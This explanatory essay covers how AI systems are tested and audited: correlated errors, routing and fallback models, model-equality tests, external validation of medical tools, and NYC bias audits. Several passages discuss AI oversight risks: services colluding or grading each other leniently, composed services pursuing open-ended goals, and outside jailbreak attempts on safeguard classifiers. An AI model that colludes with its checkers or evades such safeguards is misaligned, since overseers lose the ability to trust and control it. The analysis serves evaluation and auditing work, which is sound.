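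Shared models also attract more scrutiny, since more people use them and finding a fault in them is more valuable. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 appears about a hundred times in a million requests, but a clinic with 1,000 requests a day would see it about once every ten days and might take it for a clerical slip. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when hiring depends on one ranking than when it results from many rankings interacting. These advantages depend on someone collecting complaints from all the deployments. A repair may also fail to reach customers who kept an older version or fine-tuned their own copy. Because a repair could itself be faulty, the vendor would be wise to release it to one or two customers first.

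Separate systems can fail where they connect, even if each works as designed. Suppose a clinic's intake system records 3 April as 3/4 and its scheduling system, from another vendor, reads that as 4 March. The patient gets the wrong date, although each system passes its own tests and meets its specification. Preventing this is the job of whoever is responsible for the whole process, but a clinic that bought its systems one at a time may have no such person. Twenty systems have 190 possible pairs, and although most never exchange data, someone has to know which ones do.

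When every step in a chain has to succeed, the chain fails more often if the steps' errors are independent than if they tend to occur together. If two steps each fail 10 percent of the time, at least one fails in 19 percent of cases when the errors are independent, 14.5 percent when their correlation is 0.5, and 10 percent when they always fail together. But independent errors help when one system can replace or check another. A hospital might therefore reasonably use one model throughout a process and a different one to check the result.

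### Bounded services and systems without a defined scope

Some people favour many separate systems because they think this is the safer way to build very capable AI. K. Eric Drexler makes the most detailed proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, whereas earlier writers had mostly pictured a single agent pursuing its own goals. A translation service could know a great deal about the world and surpass every human translator without pursuing any goal beyond the translation. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive AI services" because it includes the service of developing new services, so together they could cover any task.

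Drexler expects separate services to be safer because developers can restrict the information and resources each one receives, people can guide the work between steps, and the services can compete with and check one another. He argues that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

Unlike the restrictions, the checks require the services to be independent. Drexler defines services by what they do, not by how developers build them, so fifty services could all run on one general-purpose model. He also favours pooling experience across deployments, as makers of self-driving cars do, which speeds up learning but can spread the same errors. Suppose one service gives a wrong answer 10 percent of the time and a second, equally accurate one checks it by answering the same question. A mistake gets through only if both make the same one. That happens in at most 1 percent of cases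 if their errors are independent, but in up to 5.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5.

Kim and colleagues found this weakness when they used language models to grade other models. The graders marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer. This can happen without collusion, so preventing collusion would not solve it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that a different kind of checker, such as a fixed program that tests the output, can check independently for the faults it covers. A person still has to decide what the system ought to do.

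In the abstract of their 2024 paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, Gebru and Torres add that developers can't properly document the enormous datasets such systems need.

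In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru compared the pursuit of general AI to designing one vehicle for any number of passengers on land and at sea. She proposed a federation of small organisations that build language tools for their own communities, share data and offer customers a single interface. This would keep local knowledge in each tool, but the federation would have to maintain the connections between the tools. MIT News reported that the journalist Karen Hao made a similar case for narrow systems, using the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. AlphaFold shows what a narrow system can achieve, but many jobs don't have inputs and outputs that are as easy to define.

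The argument from testing is strongest against a product offered for any purpose, because testers can't list all the situations in which it will be used. It is weaker against a general-purpose model inside a product with one defined task. A hospital that uses such a model only to draft discharge notes can test it on discharge notes, but it should also test what happens when someone tries to make the model do something else, since the model still has its other abilities.

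Gebru's main example is OpenAI's Whisper, a fairly narrow product that transcribes and translates speech. She says it has inserted invented sentences into transcripts, including one about a man with a knife, and she blames the attempt to make one model do everything. But transcription has a defined input and output, and a tester can find invented sentences by comparing transcripts with recordings. The example is better evidence that a model can fail in unfamiliar ways than that nobody can test it.

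Critics of the services approach reply that general agents are more useful. A business owner may want to give an AI system a broad goal, such as increasing sales, and leave it to work out the steps with little supervision. With bounded services, someone has to choose the tasks and combine the results. If general agents save that labour, companies will have a strong incentive to build them even if services are safer. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will settle on bounded services without regulation, but it doesn't count against the safety of those services.

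The critics also argue that combined services can act like a single agent. Suppose a company connects a planning service to others that search the web, write programs and make payments, and lets the planner keep calling them until it reaches a target. Each service has a bounded task, but together they pursue an open-ended goal. Drexler maintains that a system of many agents is not equivalent to one agent, but acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study. Using a different model for each service would not remove the problem, because the open-ended goal comes from how the company connected them. The company would have to limit the combination as a whole, for example by capping its spending and requiring a person's approval before it makes a payment or starts a new task.

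## What a test result says about a particular deployment

Customers usually choose an AI system based on tests that someone else ran. A clinic that buys a medical-notes tool has probably seen the underlying model's score on a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), and perhaps the results of a trial at another clinic. Either result may not apply to the clinic buying the tool. The vendor may be serving a different model from the one tested, or the instructions, tools and other software around it may have changed. The clinic's staff and patients may also differ from those in the trial.

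### The service behind a model name

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, contained several models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The router considered the conversation's type and difficulty, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for the disappointing launch.

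The accuracy of a routed service is a weighted average. If the router sends a share *q* of requests to the reasoning model, overall accuracy is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*,

where *r* and *f* are the accuracies of the reasoning and fast models on the requests that each one receives. With *r* = 90 percent, *f* = 70 percent and *q* = one quarter, the service is right 75 percent of the time. A tester who selects the reasoning model by name may report something near 90. Retraining the router can also change the result while both models stay exactly as they were. OpenAI planned to merge the models into one, but was still routing requests in GPT-5.1 that November, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from its documentation.

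In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which routes some requests to another model for safety reasons. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If they flag it as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also offered the model underlying Fable 5 to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed.

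Anthropic said that under 5 percent of sessions included a fallback to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded fallbacks in about 8 percent of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions. The figures are compatible because sessions and tasks are different units, and benchmarks contain more advanced science than most people's work does.

How much the fallback matters depends a lot on the subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI, one that accepted Opus 4.8's answers when Fable 5 refused and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, so Opus 4.8 had supplied about 40 percent of the correct answers in the higher score. This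 difference matters for a chemistry laboratory, though an accountant could reasonably ignore it.

Even with a complete record of the fallbacks, a test can be scored in more than one way. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a test of the next version in which other Claude models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in the benchmark SRE Bench. The score was 22.90 percent (60 tasks) with their help and 10.69 percent (28 tasks) when every assisted task counted as a failure. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42 percent. That figure doesn't show how well it would have done alone on the other 195, because the classifiers did not pick the 67 tasks at random, and those tasks may have been easier.

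A customer's settings determine which of these scores is relevant. Anthropic's programming interface refuses a flagged request unless the customer has turned on fallback to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that customers can name up to three fallback models or accept Anthropic's default, which may change. Each response names the model that produced it. Testers also choose whether to use fallback, and Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a setting for it.

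Once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later requests can go straight to that fallback model for about an hour. A benchmark that asks each question in a new conversation would not measure this. Suppose a pharmacist asks about a toxic chemical and then asks ten ordinary questions in the same conversation. The weaker fallback model may answer all eleven, although only the first was flagged.

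Invisible changes are harder to test for. At launch, Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, which lists methods such as altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal values and light fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated this would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 74 percent chance of including none that are affected. But a laboratory measuring Fable 5's ability to do AI research might have tested a deliberately weakened system without knowing it. After researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) it would make these safeguards visible.

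A vendor can also enter one version of a model in a public ranking and release another. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The experimental version ranked second, but the version developers could download ranked 32nd when the site's operators added it.

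Private testing can inflate a score even if the vendor releases exactly the version it entered. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4, and found that a few companies could withdraw scores they did not like. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high through luck alone. Retesting the winning variant would remove that advantage.

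An older problem is that a model can be updated while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Those marks could have broken a product that ran the code as it came, but might have made little difference to one whose software already removed them.

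Many vendors now let customers request a fixed version, but the service behind it can still change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that vendors may replace the software or hardware that runs a model, or change the model to block a new form of misuse. Vendors can also update safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. Fable 5's name did not change, but scores from June that include refused biology questions may no longer describe the service.

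### Comparing two services by their outputs

A customer who can't see a vendor's parameters can still check whether the vendor's service behaves like a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The test has to compare the whole range of answers, because language models choose words partly at random and the same model can give two different answers to the same question.

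1. The tester picks prompts that resemble the intended work. In the main experiments there were 25, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the service, with the same settings for randomness and length.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same word fragment or character. It averages these counts for pairs within the trusted sample (*A*), pairs within the service's sample (*B*) and pairs with one answer from each (*C*).
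4. The program calculates the distance *A* + *B* − 2*C*. If both samples come from the same source, answers should match across the samples about as often as within them, and the distance should be near zero.
5. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the program shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates it. If the real distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the services differ.

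For example, suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions, two from the service match at 26, and one from each match at 19. The distance is 20 + 26 − 2 × 19 = 8. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The service's 26 matches, compared with the trusted copy's 20, would also show that the service varies its answers less.

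In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a model that had been compressed or that put a hidden watermark in its text. It was much less likely to detect a mild form of compression that stores each parameter in 16 bits. It always detected the replacement of a model with one from a different family, and it detected swaps between some closely related Llama models about three times in four. It could also detect that a model had been briefly fine-tuned on computer code, using only the model's continuations of Wikipedia text, so a change intended for one task can affect the model's answers on another.

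Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted a service if it matched the published model at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven services matched neither, including all four from Perplexity. One of those differed from the real Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

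These results do not show that a vendor had swapped the model behind any of the eleven services. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest vendors also change the range of answers through default instructions, penalties for repetition and the settings that control randomness. A difference also may not mean the answers are worse. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance and the gap in accuracy. A customer who finds a difference should ask the vendor about it and rerun any accuracy test that matters.

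A pass can't prove that the models are the same, a limit that Glukhov identified in all tests of behaviour. *DiFR* (2025) adds that these tests show that the outputs are statistically consistent with a reference model, but many different computations could produce such outputs. The vendor and the auditor can make the check stricter by using the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. The correct model should then give nearly the same words each time.

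A vendor might also replace the model for only a few requests. If 5 percent go to a cheaper model, a sample of 250 answers contains only about 12 from it, and their effect on the average may be too small to notice. *API-TAIL* therefore looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model, on the reasoning that an honest change of settings shifts the whole batch. Flagship models cost much more than budget ones (*KBF*, 2026), which gives resellers a motive to substitute.

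Customers of a closed model such as Claude or GPT have no published parameters to compare it with. They can save a sample of answers on the day they approve the service and compare later samples with it. This detects a change but doesn't identify the model on either date. Cheaper methods make frequent checks practical. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the probabilities that some services report for each word, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the text. It searches for prompts where two next words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. It detected small, deliberate changes about as well as methods that use word probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

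### Instructions, tools and agent software

A customer who has confirmed that the model is the right one still can't assume it will reach its published score, because instructions and tools affect the result. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only details such as spacing and punctuation in the prompts for existing tests made the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model vary by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and the figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to what a customer should expect today. The finding does show why the medical comparisons described earlier changed when researchers chose the best prompt for each model.

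Agent software lets a model act in several steps, for example by opening files, running programs and reading the results. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this software by having GPT-4 Turbo try to repair 300 real software faults. Changing only the software around the model raised the share it repaired from 11 percent with an ordinary command line to 18 percent with an interface built for language models, which had simpler commands for searching and editing files.

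The same tool can help one model much more than another. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Better models can also need less help. Earlier Claude models struggled with *Pokémon FireRed* even with extra software to help them, but Fable 5 finished it using only images of the screen. Both examples come from the developer, and two games are a small sample, but they suggest that customers can't assume a tool will improve one model's score as much as it improved another's.

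Agents being compared often differ in both model and software. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent in OpenAI's Codex software. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code, counting only tasks without a fallback. A company can't tell from this one-point gap which model would do better in its own software. It would have to run both models in that software on the same tasks to find out.

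### Patients and users who differ from those in the test

In medicine, external validation means testing a system on people from outside the place or group it was developed on. A well-known case is Epic's sepsis model, which was meant to warn hospital staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is an American company whose patient-record software many hospitals use. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

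The Michigan team measured how often Epic's model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but the team found 63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 33 percent of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83 percent of those without it (its specificity). Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap, but a hospital relying on Epic's figures would have expected a much better warning system.

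Even when sensitivity and specificity carry over perfectly, the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the condition is. The share of positive results that are correct is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose a system has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and a specialist clinic tests it on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. It correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy patients. A positive result is right 180 times out of 260, or 69 percent of the time.

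A general practice then uses the same system on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the disease. The system correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Now only 18 of 116 positive results, or about 16 percent, are right. Overall accuracy is 90 percent in both places, so a buyer who looks only at accuracy would miss the difference. The practice needs to plan for more than five false alarms for every case the system correctly flags.

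In Michigan, 7 percent of hospital stays involved sepsis. At that prevalence, a system with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 40 percent of its alerts. Wong and colleagues found that the model was right in 12 percent, so prevalence alone can't explain the poor result. The model was also bad at separating patients with sepsis from those without it.

The people using a system can change a result as much as the mix of patients does. In the Oxford-led study *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios. Participants had to name a likely condition and choose what to do, from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally consult.

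When the chatbots were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent, on average. Participants using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than participants using their usual sources. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion along with wrong ones and did not choose it. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did not reliably predict how well real people would do.

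The chatbots in that trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. But participants had trouble exchanging information with the chatbot, so only another trial with people, not a newer model's higher exam score, could show that the gap had closed. Watson for Oncology's agreement rates likewise did not show how patients would fare.

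### Testing for safety on the model or in its setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that most safety questions can't be answered without knowing where and how people will use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, and an honest colleague could send the same words. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to.

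A developer could prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

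Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They still want experts to attack models in tests (red teaming), but mainly to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outside groups to lead this work because a company has little reason to look for dangers it can't remove.

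Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting. He objects to blanket statements that exclude either. His position is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of it in their exceptions. The harder disagreement is over how many dangers are like phishing, where the model contributes something ordinary and the harm comes from elsewhere.

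CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes tests for dangerous capabilities as measuring what a model could enable a person to do, or sometimes do itself. For example, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without specific training for the task. This ability could help people design gene therapies or dangerous viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that the information models gave about pathogens was already on the internet. That argument does not cover new predictions about unpublished viruses, though anyone wanting to cause harm would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

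Testing the model directly is especially useful when developers publish its parameters, because anyone can then remove the filters around it or fine-tune it. UK AISI notes that checking such a system's inputs and outputs does not let auditors assess the risks from later modifications. A test of one deployment with good filters would reveal little about what other people could do with the same parameters.

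Anthropic used both approaches for the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ran the virus-shell test on Mythos 5 to find out what the model could do. For cybersecurity, it tested Fable 5 with its classifiers set to block flagged requests, and the classifiers prevented any progress on the tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test, so Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack them. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, they found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests), although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

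The capability results apply to every product that contains the model, provided the testers gave the model tools as good as any a user could add. The safeguard results apply only to products that use those classifiers with that month's tuning. Anthropic says it has kept revising the safeguards since launch. A revision that lets more harmless biology questions through could also let a harmful one through, so testers have to repeat the attacks after each change. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither kind of test can show whether a particular email is part of a fraud.

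### What carries over to another deployment

A clinic can reuse much of the evidence from the vendor and other clinics, but each kind depends on different things staying the same.

| Evidence | Other deployments can reuse it if | A new test is necessary when |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities of the model | They use the same parameters and no better tools | The vendor retrains the model or better tools appear |
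| Resistance of safeguards to attack | They have the same filters and routing | The vendor changes either one |
| Accuracy on a task | The model, instructions, tools and kinds of input match | Any of these changes enough to affect the answers |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Patients and records are also similar | The mix of patients or the way staff record data changes |
| Success of people using the system | Users have similar knowledge and duties | A different group starts to use it |

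The clinic should not copy the share of positive results that were correct elsewhere. If sensitivity and specificity are the same at the clinic, it can calculate its own share from local prevalence. Checking that they are the same takes more patients than many clinics have. With 100 patients who have the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Finding those 100 means testing about 500 patients at 20 percent prevalence, or 5,000 at 2 percent. A clinic that tests 20 patients a day would need 250 working days to test 5,000.

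Clinics that run the same configuration could pool their cases to reach a large enough sample sooner, as long as they compare results between sites. Otherwise, good results at the larger clinics could hide a failure at a small one with unusual patients. Each clinic can also run a small test before it starts using the system. If a fault affects one note in twenty, a doctor who carefully checks 50 notes has a 92 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

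## How an audit defines the system it examines

Regulators, job applicants and other hospitals may act on an audit report, often without having seen the system, so the auditor has to state exactly what the findings cover. Comparing two systems with Ferrario's checklist requires this kind of record for each one.

Suppose an auditor is checking a medical-notes tool that a vendor sells to several clinics. The object could be the underlying model, the tool as the vendor sells it, or the tool as one clinic runs it. The auditor then records the full configuration, including the version of each component. The purpose might be drafting notes for a doctor to sign, but not suggesting diagnoses. The population is the patients and doctors whose notes the auditor samples. The period covers the dates of those notes and the date the findings lapse. The standard sets what counts as passing, such as no more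 than one wrong dose in 200 notes.

Without these details, a true finding can mislead. If an audit reports that the tool gets 98 percent of doses right, that figure may come from tests on adults when the reader treats children, or from tests with instructions that the vendor replaced in March. The auditor also has to set the standard before seeing the results, since an auditor who picks it afterwards can usually find one that the system meets.

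### Audits of the provider, the model and the application

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose dividing the work among three audits, each with its own object.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, incentives, responsibilities and risk management | Staff, internal documents and training data | A confidential report to management, with extracts for regulators and developers |
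| Model | Performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract training data, before anyone adapts the model | The parameters and training data | A report on the model's abilities and limits |
| Application | Whether a product's purpose is lawful and within the model's intended uses, and how its outputs affect people | Usually only inputs, outputs and public documents | A public summary, and logs of the product's effects over time |

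The audits use one another's results. An application auditor uses the model report to check whether a product's developers allowed for the model's known limits. Logs from the product go back to the model's developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for acting on them.

Model, application and governance audits can't replace one another. A model auditor might use TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but Mökander and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. Whether a product discriminates unfairly depends on the setting and the local law, so they leave that question mostly to the application audit. But an application auditor who sees only the inputs and outputs of the notes tool might discover that it misreads dates without learning that the vendor's contract assistant has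 the same fault. A governance audit could establish that the vendor tests every release and records complaints, even if the current release misreads dates.

The scheme leaves out governance audits for the companies that build on a model, which Mökander and colleagues considered but thought impractical because there were too many such companies. An application audit checks for a plan to monitor the product, but a clinic may lack the staff to carry it out.

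The model audit also takes place before anyone adapts the model, so it doesn't suit current services well. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack Claude Fable 5, they tested the model together with its classifiers. That combination falls between the model audit and the application audit, and many products can depend on it. It should probably be audited separately, and Mökander and colleagues accept that further layers are possible.

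### Pooled bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much an audit depends on the choice of data and of the object examined. The law, enforced since July 2023, bans the use of certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

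Whether the law covers a piece of software depends on how the employer uses it. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another running identical software does not.

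An auditor of a tool that selects candidates calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share to get the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

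Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law does not require any action based on the audit's results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The law also makes employers, not vendors, responsible for having the audit done.

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit only if it has given the auditor data from its own use or has never used the tool. In one of the rule's examples, an employer has three years of data, enough for a statistically significant audit. It may rely on its own data or on pooled data that includes its own, but not on artificial test data. The employers in a pool don't have to be filling the same kinds of job.

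Pooling data across employers helps when each has few applicants. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to one employer and the tool selects ten of the men. Selecting eight women gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.8, which meets the four-fifths threshold, but selecting seven gives 0.7, so one applicant can change the result. A larger sample is steadier, but it can hide what happens at a single employer.

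| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |
| Employer B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 540 of 1,200 (45%) | 0.90 |

Employer B has supplied its data, so it is allowed to publish the pooled ratio of 0.90 and leave out its own ratio of 0.60. The software may be identical at both employers, and B's ratio could differ because B set a higher cut-off score or is hiring for different jobs.

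Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer selects half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, and another selects a tenth of each. If men mostly apply to the first employer and women to the second, women will have a much lower selection rate in the pooled figures.

When a tool only scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But the employer may interview only the top 20 scorers, and this cut-off is another part of the configuration. If 14 of those 20 are men, the ratio for women at that cut-off is 6/14, or 0.43.

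### What reviews of the published audits found

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law. *Null Compliance*, an earlier study that found only 13 reports, pointed out that employers have wide latitude to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools.

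It was often unclear what an audit described. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 percent of audits. In 86 percent, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish that date. Without version numbers, they also could not tell whether a change in the tool explained a change in results between 2023 and 2024.

Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue posted audits with many identical figures, probably because the audits shared an underlying analysis. This may be legal under the pooling rule, but a job applicant who reads one of the audits learns little about the employer. At least one audit used scores from a random-number function as test data, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

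The population was also uncertain, because 83 percent of audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 are women, the selection rate for women could be from 30 percent (45 of 150) to 63 percent (95 of 150), and the impact ratio could be as low as 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of impact ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

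New York City's own checks were weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts the bias audits the law requires. The city declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. A small number of complaints is poor support for that view, since 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces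 the law.

Enforcement may become stricter, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained funding, staff and a research and analytics division. The extra staff would probably catch missing dates and unpublished reports, but a pooled audit can hide one employer's results and still comply with the rule.

### Inventories and identifiers

An employer needs to list its tools before it can arrange audits of them. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools, customer-service chatbots and pricing models that use personal data. DLA Piper also advises employers to analyse how much weight each hiring tool's output carries in practice, because that weight determines whether Local Law 144 covers the tool.

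Public bodies also have trouble keeping track of their AI tools. A state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report them, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. Agencies could be using more tools or reporting more of them, and in either case an auditor can't tell from the total how many went unreported.

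An inventory is most useful with a separate row for each deployment. If a company lists only "Copilot", an auditor can't tell which departments use it, for which tasks or with which model. If each row includes the model version, the company can search for that version when a fault appears. Some laws also require entries in official registers, but a private inventory can include many more systems.

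Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every audit include an identifier and version number for the tool. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) goes further by proposing an identifier for each "instance" of a system, which for a chatbot is roughly one conversation with one user. The paper compares this identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's incident and maintenance history.

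The suggested identifier combines a code shared by all instances of a system with a code for the particular instance. It comes with attributes, such as the system's documentation, a database of past incidents and links to related instances. If someone told an AI agent to run a telephone scam and it started many other agents to make the calls, an investigator could follow the links from one of the callers back to the original agent.

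Chan and colleagues suggest how the identifier should respond to several kinds of change.

| Event | Effect on the identifier |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the underlying model | New system code |
| A customer fine-tunes the system | New system code, with a link to the original |
| A user starts a new conversation | New instance code |
| A user reloads a saved conversation | No change, because past incidents may still be relevant |
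| A user asks for a different answer and continues both versions | A separate identifier for each branch, with links to their common origin |
| A user combines several instances into a composite system | New identifier, with links to the parts, which may also continue to run separately |

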